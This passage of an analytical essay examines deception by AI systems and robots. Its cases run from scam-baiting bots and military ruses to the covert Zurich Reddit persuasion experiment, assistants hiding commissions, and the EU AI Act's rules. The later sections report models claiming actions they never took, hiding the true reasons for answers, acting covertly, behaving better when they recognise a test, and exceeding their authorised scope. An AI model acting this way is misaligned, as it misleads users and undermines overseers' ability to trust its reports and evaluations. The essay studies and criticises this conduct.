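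The simulation's results depend on assumptions about costs and about how well each side can detect or imitate people. The simulation still illustrates how fraud differs from the case of the car at the junction, whose false signals could make drivers distrust honest signals. Fraudsters' distrust of the people who answer them protects the public. One scam-baiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) dreams of having 30 bots constantly talking to a call centre with 30 workers.

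But if such bots became common, honest callers might become suspicious too. Clinic staff who call an elderly patient and hear a long story about a cat might assume they have reached a bot and hang up.

### Decoy computers and mistaken targets

Security teams deceive intruders in a similar way. A *honeypot* is a decoy computer that looks valuable but has no legitimate use. A company might set up a server that appears to hold its payroll records, fill it with invented salaries, and record all activity on it. An intruder spends time on the decoy instead of the real payroll, and the company learns the intruder's methods. Spokoyny and colleagues mention a project in which a language model creates the fake environment that a hacker explores. Satyam and colleagues think research on such systems supports the broader idea that defenders gain useful intelligence by keeping an attacker engaged.

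A decoy server does not contact anyone, so it rarely deceives people who have not gone looking where they shouldn't. An employee who opens a decoy payroll file by accident loses nothing, as long as the company does not treat the resulting alarm as proof of guilt.

Scam-baiting systems have less evidence of who is a wrongdoer. Wise (2024), in *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers*, reports that O2 put the number of Daisy, its AI "granny", on lists that scammers use to find victims. This makes innocent callers unlikely, but someone who misdialled would lose a few minutes and perhaps worry about what sounds like a confused old woman.

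A text conversation that lasts for weeks could do more harm, such as to a lonely man who writes to one of CHATTERBOX's invented people because he likes her posts. To guard against this, Spokoyny and colleagues designed their system never to make the first contact or write again to someone who has stopped replying. During the study, a person had to approve the first ten exchanges with each new contact, and the researchers ended any conversation that did not clearly look like a scam. The email system that Siadati and colleagues studied writes first, to addresses collected from earlier scam messages. They say "with high confidence" that these addresses belong to known scammers, though a scammer may have been using an innocent person's hijacked account.

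Other people involved in the fraud are neither simply guilty nor simply innocent. Spokoyny and colleagues report considerable evidence that many workers who carry out long investment scams are victims of human trafficking. Satyam and colleagues note that mule accounts commonly belong to people who were tricked, for example by a fake job offer. A bank that closes such an account stops the thefts but may also cut off someone who did not know she was moving stolen money.

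These complications don't make it wrong to lie to a scammer on the phone, because he might otherwise rob somebody. But they limit what the deceiver may do with him afterwards. Banks should give account holders a chance to explain themselves. O2's launch video also let the public enjoy the callers' frustration, which is harder to justify if some scam callers are working under threat.

### Hide-and-seek robots

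In September 2010 Wagner and Arkin, two researchers at Georgia Tech, published *Acting Deceptively*, an experiment on robots that deceive an enemy. Georgia Tech said the US Office of Naval Research had funded the work and that deceptive robots might be useful in military and search and rescue operations. The paper draws on game theory and interdependence theory, which analyses how each party's outcome depends on what the other does.

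One robot hid and another looked for it. Markers stood along the paths to the possible hiding places, so the seeker could work out where the hider had gone from which ones had fallen. The hider knocked down the markers on one path, then turned round and hid somewhere else. The blog Moral Machines (2010) reports that the hider escaped in 75% of the trials and failed to knock over the right markers in the other 25%.

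The failures were therefore mechanical, and the blog mentions no trial in which the seeker saw through the trick. This makes the success rate hard to interpret. Wagner and Arkin acknowledged this in a passage quoted in Quiet Babylon's *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart*, writing that a successful result may reveal only "a weak mark", a victim who is easy to fool. Sharkey and Sharkey also remark that the deception was hand-coded. The programmers, not the robot, worked out that a false trail would mislead its pursuer. By contrast, probably nobody planned CICERO's excuse about a girlfriend, which came from a model trained on millions of human messages.

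### Ruses, perfidy and the autonomous vehicle

A false trail of this kind would generally be lawful in war. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, permits *ruses*, which mislead an enemy without breaking any rule of the law of war. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*. Perfidy means leading him to believe that the law of war entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

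Article 38 separately bans misusing the red cross, the flag of truce and other protective signs, even when nobody gets hurt. The table shows how both articles apply to an autonomous military vehicle.

| What the vehicle does | How the rules probably apply |
|---|---|
| Drives towards a false destination | A lawful ruse |
| Stops as if it had broken down, then fires | Probably a ruse, because a broken machine has no legal protection |
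| Shows a white flag and drives away when the enemy holds fire | Not perfidy under Article 37, since nobody is killed, injured or captured, but a misuse of the flag under Article 38 |
| Shows a white flag and shoots the soldiers who approach | Perfidy, if the enemy believed that people were surrendering |
| Carries ammunition under a red cross | A misuse of the emblem under Article 38, even if it never fires |
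| Uses a red cross to get close and kills soldiers | Perfidy, as well as a misuse of the emblem |

The fourth case depends on whether the enemy thinks the vehicle has a crew. The law protects people who surrender, so an enemy who knows the vehicle is empty has no duty to spare it, and its white flag might not exploit any such duty. But soldiers at a distance often cannot tell whether a vehicle has a crew, and the trick works when they believe it does.

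Intention is harder to establish. A commander who orders the false surrender clearly intends to betray the enemy's confidence. Suppose instead that the vehicle learned in simulation that enemies stop shooting when it halts and lowers its gun. Nobody chose this tactic, and it is doubtful whether a machine can have the intention that Article 37 requires, though the soldiers it kills are just as betrayed. Under the principles of robotics, the responsible person would be among those who trained, tested and deployed the vehicle. If testers have seen the behaviour and the commander sends the vehicle out anyway, it is much easier to say that he intends the deception.

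The reason for the ban also applies to machines. If a white flag often conceals an attack, soldiers will shoot at the next person who raises one, even if that person is really surrendering. A single false surrender can give its side a brief advantage but lead to prisoners being killed for the rest of the war. Software would make this worse because every vehicle running the same program could use the same learned tactic.

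### Why the grounds are not interchangeable

A Diplomacy player may lie because the other players accepted lying when they joined, whether or not any of them deserves to be deceived. The permission therefore covers only what they accepted. Daisy does not need permission from the fraudster, who could avoid her by not trying to rob people. But only a caller's guilt justifies her deception, so she has no justification for deceiving someone who has dialled a wrong number.

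The law of war permits ruses but forbids perfidy, whether or not the enemy has consented to being deceived or done anything wrong. The same rules apply to an invader and the country he invades. A soldier defending his home might argue, by analogy with Daisy, that an aggressor has no right to the truth about anything, including a white flag. The law rejects this argument because other soldiers on both sides will later need white flags to be trusted.

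This suggests a limit for the other cases. Even when an opponent has no right to the truth, other people may rely on the signal that the deceiver uses. A scam-baiting bot that pretends to be forgetful doesn't exploit a signal that the public needs to trust. A bot that posed as a hospital or an emergency line would, even if it fooled only thieves. Diplomacy is designed so that promises aren't binding, but the league's members also relied on an unspoken assumption that they were playing with people, and CICERO made that assumption less safe.

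### Arkin's doubts

Ronald Arkin, who built the hide-and-seek robots with Alan Wagner, later expressed doubts about this kind of research. His 2018 essay for *Technology and Society* describes four successful demonstrations by his group: hiding from an enemy, misdirecting an enemy, feigning strength, and deceiving someone for that person's own benefit. *Time* magazine had listed the work among the best inventions of 2010, but another writer said the researchers might have made "a terrible, terrible mistake".

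Arkin thinks deception is widely accepted in military use, and mentions that the US Army has a field manual on it. He worries about whether anyone can keep a robot's ability to deceive within the setting it was developed for. He asks whether people have a basic right not to be deceived by robots, and deliberately leaves the question open. He also complains that researchers have no guidelines at all, which was not quite true in 2018 because Principle 4 and BS 8611 already dealt with deception. But neither includes guidance for researchers on keeping a military capacity out of civilian products.

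His worry about containment applies more to newer systems than to his own. The hiding robot's trick works only where there are markers to knock over. Brown and colleagues say one can imagine using CICERO's method to teach someone a skill or to defraud someone of money. CHATTERBOX's stock of lonely characters, consistent life stories and artificial selfies is close to what a romance scammer would want. At least one scammer who contacted it was apparently already using a language model to polish his messages.

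Arkin's working definition of deception is a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. It covers a robot that misleads its owner as well as one that misleads an enemy. He warns that people "may not be able to believe or trust" their own intelligent devices.

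## Assistants and robots that hide their purposes from users

A customer expects her shopping assistant to work for her, so she relies on its advice and may not check it. A hidden purpose can therefore harm her in a way it could not harm someone already on guard, such as an enemy who expects a commander to hide his plans.

A travel company may tell its booking assistant to keep its instructions private, and the assistant may tell a customer who asks that they are private. The customer then knows that she lacks some information. If the company instead tells the assistant to recommend whichever hotels pay the highest commission and describe them as the best value, the company is concealing what the assistant is for. The assistant may also have learned in training that customers rate it highly when it reports success, so it tells a man that his room is booked when the booking has failed. The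 company did not want this and may not know about it.

### The robot that looks away

A household robot that turns its eyes away while recording with a second camera could collect the same footage as a camera hidden in a smoke alarm. Danaher thinks the robot can do a further wrong, which he explains using the philosopher Avishai Margalit's theory of betrayal.

Margalit distinguishes thin relations from thick ones. A purchase is a thin relation, because a contract sets out the few things each side owes the other. Family and friendship are thick relations, held together by a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry unwritten duties of loyalty. Betrayal gives the betrayed person good reason to reconsider what a thick relation meant, and it usually involves a third party, such as a spouse's lover.

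In the robot's case, the third party is whoever receives the footage. If a woman talks to a companion robot every evening for two years and then learns that it was filming her for an advertiser, she has lost her privacy and also has to reconsider what those conversations meant.

Danaher does not claim that every robot can betray people. A robot barista or a self-driving car may have only a thin relation with its customers, and other moral considerations can then override its duties fairly easily. Loyalty in a thick relation is harder to override. He thinks a company's need for marketing data could hardly justify secret recording. A government trying to prevent a terrorist attack might have a better case, though the usual objections to surveillance would still apply.

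Danaher also argues that a companion robot owes its loyalty to the user, because she shares her life with it. He rejects the argument a manufacturer might make that the robot is loyal to the manufacturer and may deceive the user on its behalf. He even expects companion robots to deceive outsiders for their users' sake, as a father might cover for a son who has vandalised something. When several people live with one robot, its loyalties may conflict, which he compares to having more than one friend. The comparison is imperfect because one member of the household may own the robot and hold its password.

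### Whether a machine can betray anyone

Margalit suggests that only humans have thick relations. The robot may store a record of the woman's evenings, but those evenings probably mean nothing to it, so arguably there was never a friendship to betray.

Danaher answers with his ethical behaviourism, the view that people should treat a robot's friendship as genuine for ethical purposes if the robot has behaved like a friend for long enough. He thinks critics who call all robot affection fake cannot easily explain why the hidden camera is especially wrong.

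People say that a man who courts a widow only for her savings betrays her trust, even though he never loved her. He invited her to rely on him and then used her reliance against her. By the same reasoning, a company that sells a robot as a companion may betray its buyer, whatever the robot feels. This explanation also places the blame on people, as the drafters of the principles wanted.

The law already requires loyalty in some relationships that don't depend on friendship. Lawyers, trustees and company directors have *fiduciary* duties, which require them to put a client's or beneficiary's interests ahead of their own. Danaher says that similar duties for robots, or for the people who control them, could protect users without any assumption about thick relations. His reservations are that these duties now cover only a narrow range of professional relationships, and that relying on them alone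 would ignore the good that robots might do as companions. The fiduciary approach still seems better for the booking assistant, because a secret commission would wrong its customer whether or not the customer was fond of it.

Danaher wants special forms of transparency and trust-building but leaves open how to achieve them. He also asks whether people are so vulnerable to betrayal that society should not allow social robots. Two ethicists he discusses, Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, want robots to signal clearly what they are doing and how they differ from humans. For the household robot, a manufacturer could wire a light to each camera so that software could not turn off the light while the camera was on.

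### AI accounts that argued with strangers

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to join these debates without telling the other participants.

Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the system worked. The system selected posts that a language model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first inferred the gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation of the post's author from their last 100 posts and comments. In the third condition, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The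 system wrote 16 candidate replies, a language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. A researcher reviewed every comment.

| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2–3% |

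The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. But they analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because they discarded posts that were later deleted. If losing an argument affects whether people delete their posts, excluding those posts could have distorted the results. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or fewer than eight deltas per hundred comments. The profiling, the most intrusive part of the design, made no clear difference.

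Many of the accounts also made up personal identities. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the forum's moderators list AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The AI claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 42.9% of them. It appealed to experience in about 65% and to formal credentials in only 4%.

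These inventions make the comparison with humans hard to interpret. People on the forum can lie too, but most of them presumably argue from their own experience, whereas the AI could invent whatever personal history suited the argument. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the effect came from better reasoning.

In a blog post, Willison quotes a planned prompt that told the AI not to lie about facts but allowed it to make up a persona. In Danaher's terms, the prompt prohibited external-state deception but allowed the AI to deceive people about itself. That distinction does not hold in a debate, because a speaker's history can be part of the evidence, as when someone arguing about rape says that he was raped.

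Danaher's account of betrayal fits this case poorly, because the users and the AI accounts were strangers. But the users had relied on the forum's rule against undisclosed AI, which the researchers admitted breaking.

### What researchers owe the people they deceive

Researchers sometimes have good reason to mislead participants, since people may behave differently if they know what a study is measuring. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list four conditions for waiving informed consent under US federal rules. The research must involve no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights or welfare, and the study must be impractical without the waiver. Where appropriate, researchers must also give participants more information afterwards. These rules did not govern a Swiss university, but they are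 useful for comparison.

The university told the moderators that the risks were minimal, but Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell, worried that people on the forum might stop trusting that they were arguing with humans.

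The waiver's effect on users' rights is also in doubt. A data protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that media reports pointed to possible breaches of the law, particularly in the profiling of users.

The researchers said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Labeling each comment would have done so, but they could have asked the moderators for permission without alerting individual users. The moderators say they would have refused. That would have stopped the experiment on that forum, but researchers who ask for permission have to accept the possibility of refusal.

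Other researchers have studied persuasion with consent. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to take part without being told whether they would talk to a human or an AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a study whose participants learned each persuader's identity at the end, along with the correct answers to most of its questions. In the experiments reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew that they were talking to an AI and that its information might be inaccurate. Those it had urged to believe a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left.

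People can consent to a study without being told everything about its assistant's purpose. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) used an assistant instructed to suggest that experts had exaggerated a flood risk, without openly disagreeing with them. The researchers did not tell participants about this instruction, even afterwards. They judged the risk to participants to be low because the city and its flood barrier were fictional. The fictional setting protected participants from a false belief about a real flood, but they never learned that the assistant had been arguing for a side.

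The Zurich researchers answered such comparisons by arguing that paid volunteers know they are being observed, so a laboratory study cannot show how people respond to AI in an ordinary argument. They also reported that no forum user had suggested that AI wrote their comments. This is useful evidence about the danger of covert AI campaigns, although Reddit says it had detected many of the fake accounts. The researchers' argument justifies studying whether people notice AI better than it justifies inventing a rape victim, which made the results on persuasion harder to interpret.

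The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the study had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April, once the university had answered their complaint. This disclosure was incomplete, because a user who awarded a delta in November and then left the forum may still think that a survivor changed his mind. Sending a private message to each person the AI had answered would have been more reliable.

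The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). The advice was not binding, and Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* reports that the researchers did not follow it. The moderators also say the researchers switched from the value-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again.

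The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities. It first said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but later told 404 Media that they would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" (Engadget, *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*). Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also condemned it in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, although they favour experiments done openly.

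### Confidential instructions and lies about them

Companies that build products on a language model usually give it instructions that users cannot see. Companies can have ordinary reasons for hiding them. A shop may not want competitors to copy its instructions, and a language teacher may not want pupils to read the answers to an exercise.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules on what their models may hide from users. The 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec let a model decline to reveal confidential instructions but do not let a company make it lie to users about them. They also count it as misleading to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude likewise lets the model keep a company's instructions private, but prohibits it from lying or using selective truths to create false impressions.

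The booking assistant could therefore say that it has instructions it is not allowed to share, but it could not claim to have none, or call a hotel the best value when it had chosen the hotel for the commission. Failing to mention the commission would also be hard to defend, because most customers would choose differently if they knew about it.

The Model Spec instructs models not to pretend to be people. Anthropic's constitution lets a company give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A user who has set up a story in which Claude plays a human does not count as asking sincerely. Both are stricter than the Meta standards that Reuters obtained, which did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be real.

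A rule about sincere questions protects only people who think to ask whether they are talking to an AI. The Reddit users didn't think to ask, because the forum's rules had given them reason to assume that they were talking to humans. A developer's rules also don't guarantee how its models will behave. The Zurich system used earlier models from OpenAI and Anthropic and one from Meta, and according to Jaidka and Ahmed, the instructions for at least some accounts were to disregard the ethics of their exchanges.

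### Models that misreport their actions and reasons

A company can follow these rules and still deploy an assistant that misleads people, because training may have produced behaviour the company did not choose. Most of the evidence concerns assistants' false reports about their own work. In April 2025 Transluce, an independent research group, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which reports that the OpenAI reasoning model often claimed to have taken actions it could not have taken, such as running code on its own laptop, and defended these claims when users questioned them.

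OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety, includes deception rates for conversations that resembled ordinary use. OpenAI found some form of deception, such as claiming to have completed a task that the model had not done, in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also mentions occasional deception in longer tasks, including false reports of what a failed software tool had returned.

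Models can also misstate their reasons. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answers to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. Their paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Someone reading the models' reasoning would usually have missed the actual cause of the answer.

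Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reports that training o3 to reason about rules against such behaviour reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often recognised that they were being tested, which itself made them behave better, so the 0.4% figure may understate how often they would act covertly elsewhere. The scenarios were also designed to provoke misconduct, so neither figure estimates how often it happens in ordinary use.

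In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Exceeding permission differs from lying about it, since a system can overstep openly. The two are connected for users, though, because they decide what to entrust to an assistant partly by what its maker says it will not do, and that description is wrong if the assistant does it anyway.

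### Whether such behaviour shows a goal

*AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, a survey led by researchers at Peking University, tries to define deception without settling whether a machine has intentions, such as whether the booking assistant wants good ratings. On its definition, a system deceives when its signal leads someone to a belief that differs from the system's own, the person acts reasonably on that belief, and the action benefits or could benefit the system.

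The assistant's false report seems to qualify as deception. The man believes he has a room and gives five stars, which is what training rewarded. But the definition compares his belief with the assistant's, so it still depends on what machines believe. To apply it, someone must show that the assistant represented the booking as having failed.

The survey separates deception from *hallucination*, in which a system produces false or unfounded content without gaining anything from the listener's response. A single false confirmation could be either, but a developer could check many bookings to see which way the errors went. If the assistant reported successful bookings as failures about as often as the reverse, it would probably be unreliable rather than deceptive. If nearly all its errors made it look successful, the reward in training would be a more likely explanation.

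Even a consistent bias does not show that the assistant has a goal in a stronger sense. It may have copied how people write when they have finished a job, or acquired a habit that its training happened to reward. A goal would be a better explanation if the assistant pursued good ratings in different ways as circumstances changed. According to the survey, sources of deception include imitation of training data, badly specified rewards, and goals that carry over wrongly from training to new situations.

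In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on scheming AI with 1970s experiments that seemed to show apes using language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on striking anecdotes, used weak controls and described behaviour in human terms that the evidence did not justify. A model that misbehaves in an elaborate scenario may be continuing the story it was given.

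The man who arrives at a full hotel has the same complaint under either explanation, but the developer needs to know which is right because the remedies differ. More accurate data may fix a hallucination but may not fix a habit that is rewarded. The survey goes further and claims that deception is so closely tied to advanced reasoning that removing it would damage a model's intelligence. OpenAI and Apollo's large reduction in deception is evidence against this claim, though the models' awareness of being tested weakens that evidence.

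### When the designer is deceived too

Principle 4 prohibits designing robots in a deceptive way. It applies to a company that programs its assistant to conceal a commission, but only if the customer counts as vulnerable. The Zurich experiment plainly violated the requirement that a robot's machine nature be transparent, even though the people responsible had assembled and operated the system and had not built its main models.

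The principle is harder to apply to the man with the failed booking, because nobody designed the assistant to mislead him and it never hid that it was a machine. The register the drafters proposed would not help him either. The company made the assistant to report bookings accurately, and if it stated that purpose in the register, the entry would be sincere but would still mislead him.

The drafters could assume that somebody knows what a machine is for. That was true of the commander's planner, because a programmer had to enter its real goal. A large language model has no file where a developer can read its goal, so developers study its behaviour and, with less certainty, its internal activity. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, they may approve it on evidence that does not apply to ordinary use.

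The same difficulty affects Danaher's advice to check a misleading appearance by observing more of the robot's behaviour, although he recognises that a sophisticated robot might hide its intentions for its own purposes. Further observation reveals that painted eyes are fake because they do not change when somebody examines them, but it works less well for a system that responds to signs that it is being examined.

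Humans can still be held responsible despite this problem, as the drafters insisted, but the duty has to change. A developer who does not know what a model has learned can still be at fault for failing to check, or for releasing it after tests have revealed a problem. BS 8611 comes closer to this than Principle 4 does, because it treats unintentional deception as a hazard. A fuller rule would require developers to test for misleading behaviour, let outsiders repeat the tests, keep checking after release and tell users what they find. OpenAI acted on such tests when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, though outsiders have to rely largely on the company's own account of them.

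The table applies the five questions to the booking assistant.

| | It openly keeps its instructions private | The company conceals a commission | It has learned to report false success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is misled? | Nobody, if it admits that it has instructions | The customer | The customer, and perhaps the company and the developer |
| About what? | Nothing, though she lacks some details | Whose interests the advice serves | Whether the booking exists, and how the assistant behaves |
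| For whose benefit? | No deception to benefit from | The company's | No person's, though the reports may earn better ratings |
| With what consent? | She can accept the secrecy or go elsewhere | None | None, even from the company |
| Can they find out the truth? | She knows what is missing and can ask the company | Only if the company, an employee or an investigator reveals it | He can ring the hotel, but the pattern appears only when someone checks many bookings |

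The last column is unusual because the company could not have asked customers to consent to a habit it had not discovered. It can still warn them that the assistant sometimes wrongly reports success, and it can have the hotel send its own confirmation so that customers do not have to rely on the assistant's report.

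## How the European Union's AI Act bans some deception

A company that hides its booking assistant's commission might violate Principle 4, but nobody can fine it for that. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is binding law for companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, including foreign ones. Like Principle 4, it does not ban all deception. Article 5 prohibits systems that deceive, manipulate or exploit people only if they distort people's behaviour in a way that does significant harm. Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. These articles resemble the two halves of Principle 4, although there is no sign that the Act's drafters borrowed from it.

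### What counts as a deceptive technique

Article 5(1)(a) applies only when four conditions hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, supplies it for use or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They make it appreciably harder to take an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
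4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, originally limited the ban to subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly to notice. The European Parliament's amendments added manipulation and deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

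The Act doesn't define "deceptive technique". The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in 2025, define it as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing them in a way that undermines their free choice. One example is a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to scam someone. Another is a system that detects when it is being evaluated and stops its undesirable behaviour until the evaluation is over.

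The Commission accepts that a system may learn to deceive without anyone planning it, because deception improves its performance, and thinks the ban can still apply. The booking assistant that learned to falsely report success could therefore fall under Article 5, though Principle 4 hardly covers it. A system that gets facts wrong only through ordinary hallucination may fall outside the ban, especially if its provider has warned users, added safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

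A weak point in this reading is the word "purposefully", which seems to require that somebody acted on purpose. The European Commission says a technique can objectively aim to influence people even if no human meant it to, but a court might disagree. As the Commission acknowledges, its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Distorted behaviour and significant harm

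An advertisement that makes someone want a holiday influences them without distorting their behaviour in the sense of Article 5. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information to judge for themselves. Consent can also matter. For example, an app may use subliminal techniques to teach a language faster if its users know about them and freely agree.

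To decide whether behaviour has been distorted, authorities consider how the technique would affect an average member of the group it reaches, a test borrowed from EU consumer law. When a system tailors its messages to one person, they may consider the effect on that person instead. They can act before the effect occurs, but it must be substantial. The pleas that kept De Freitas's participants chatting for another minute or so would probably not be substantial enough on their own.

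The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. To judge whether it is significant, the Commission considers how severe it is, how it adds to other harms, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts. Bruises and passing discomfort are normally too minor to be significant.

The guidelines give examples of both prohibited and lawful companion apps. One app uses humanlike speech and emotional cues to make its users dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, which the guidelines treat as significant psychological harm. Another is also humanlike and makes its users more engaged, but it is lawful because it is not likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. The two could have the same persona and voice and differ only in their effect on users.

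The Act allows some deceptions because they benefit people. A chatbot may use subliminal techniques to help smokers quit, since the discomfort of quitting is temporary and worth it. A company may send its staff fake phishing emails to train them. Article 5 probably wouldn't ban Maria's robot either, unless its promise that Steven is coming home distressed her enough to cause serious harm.

The ban covers only reasonably foreseeable harm, so an illness or bereavement that providers could not have known about does not count against them. It can still apply when the provider meant well. For example, a well-being chatbot intended to make users healthier could fall under the ban if it pushes them into exercising without rest or water and one of them has a heart attack.

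### Whose vulnerability counts

Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the Commission assumes people in these groups are already less able to protect themselves.

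The Commission's example for children is a toy that praises them for taking on increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Its example for older people is a system that targets those with reduced cognitive capacity and sells them expensive treatments or unnecessary insurance. A lender that uses an algorithm to advertise ruinous loans in poor postcodes exploits their residents' economic situation. Assistive robots and learning games are lawful as long as they do not exploit users in these ways.

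"Age" covers reduced cognitive capacity even in people without dementia. A man like Wongbandue, who set out to meet Big sis Billie before his dementia screening, would have had a good chance of counting as vulnerable in the EU. A healthy widow of 40 probably would not, even in the month after her husband's death. The Commission says that loneliness and grievances can affect anyone and are not a specific social or economic situation, although temporary unemployment and debt can count as one.

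This is a list of groups, the kind of definition that Carli criticises. She proposes treating vulnerability as a matter of degree that depends on the person's situation. That would protect the widow better, but it would make it much harder for a company to know in advance whom it may not target. The Act offers a partial remedy, because a system that manipulates people through loneliness may still violate Article 5(1)(a). An authority would have to prove that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that it impaired the widow's decision.

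### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 applies whether or not a system causes harm or its users are vulnerable. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the text in force since July 2026. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they learn, clearly and no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. Other duties cover marking generated content, labelling deepfakes, and using systems that recognise emotions, as some companion apps may do.

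A provider need not disclose that a system is AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports in *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) that the Commission now applies this exception only where almost no doubt remains. Robotic companion pets do not qualify, which could affect a robot like Paro if it counts as an AI system. In its draft of May 2026, the Commission also took into account whether the likely users included older people or people with disabilities, according to another law firm, Covington.

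A second exception covers AI systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime. It requires safeguards for other people's rights and does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes. In *Concerning Law Enforcement Exemptions in Draft AI Act Transparency Guidelines*, the blogger ava quotes a passage from the May draft that gives an undercover AI agent as an example and does not limit the exception to the police.

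Suppose a phone company in Spain launched its own version of Daisy, the bot that poses as a chatty grandmother to waste fraudsters' time. The bot's purpose would fit the exception, but the company would also have to point to a law that authorises the bot. Without one, the bot would apparently have to tell fraudsters that it was AI.

The Act also excludes systems developed solely for scientific purposes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) give the example of researchers studying whether people can tell a spoken AI system from a human. The researchers do not have to disclose the AI, because that would defeat the study. If the Act had applied to the Zurich researchers, they might have claimed the same exclusion for their Reddit accounts, but complying with Article 50 would not have addressed the complaint about consent.

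The duty also requires only narrow disclosure. A booking assistant that announces it is AI does not violate Article 50 by leaving out its commission. Big sis Billie is a harder case. Its notice came at the start of the conversation, as the Act requires, but a chatbot hardly informs people clearly if it later insists that it is a real woman.

### What applies now and who enforces it

The bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) have applied since 2 February 2025, and Article 50 since 2 August 2026. A week before Article 50 took effect, the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that it postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, until December 2027 or August 2028, but left the existing bans and the duty to disclose chatbots on schedule. Providers of generative systems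 that were already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output as artificial. New bans take effect the same day on systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

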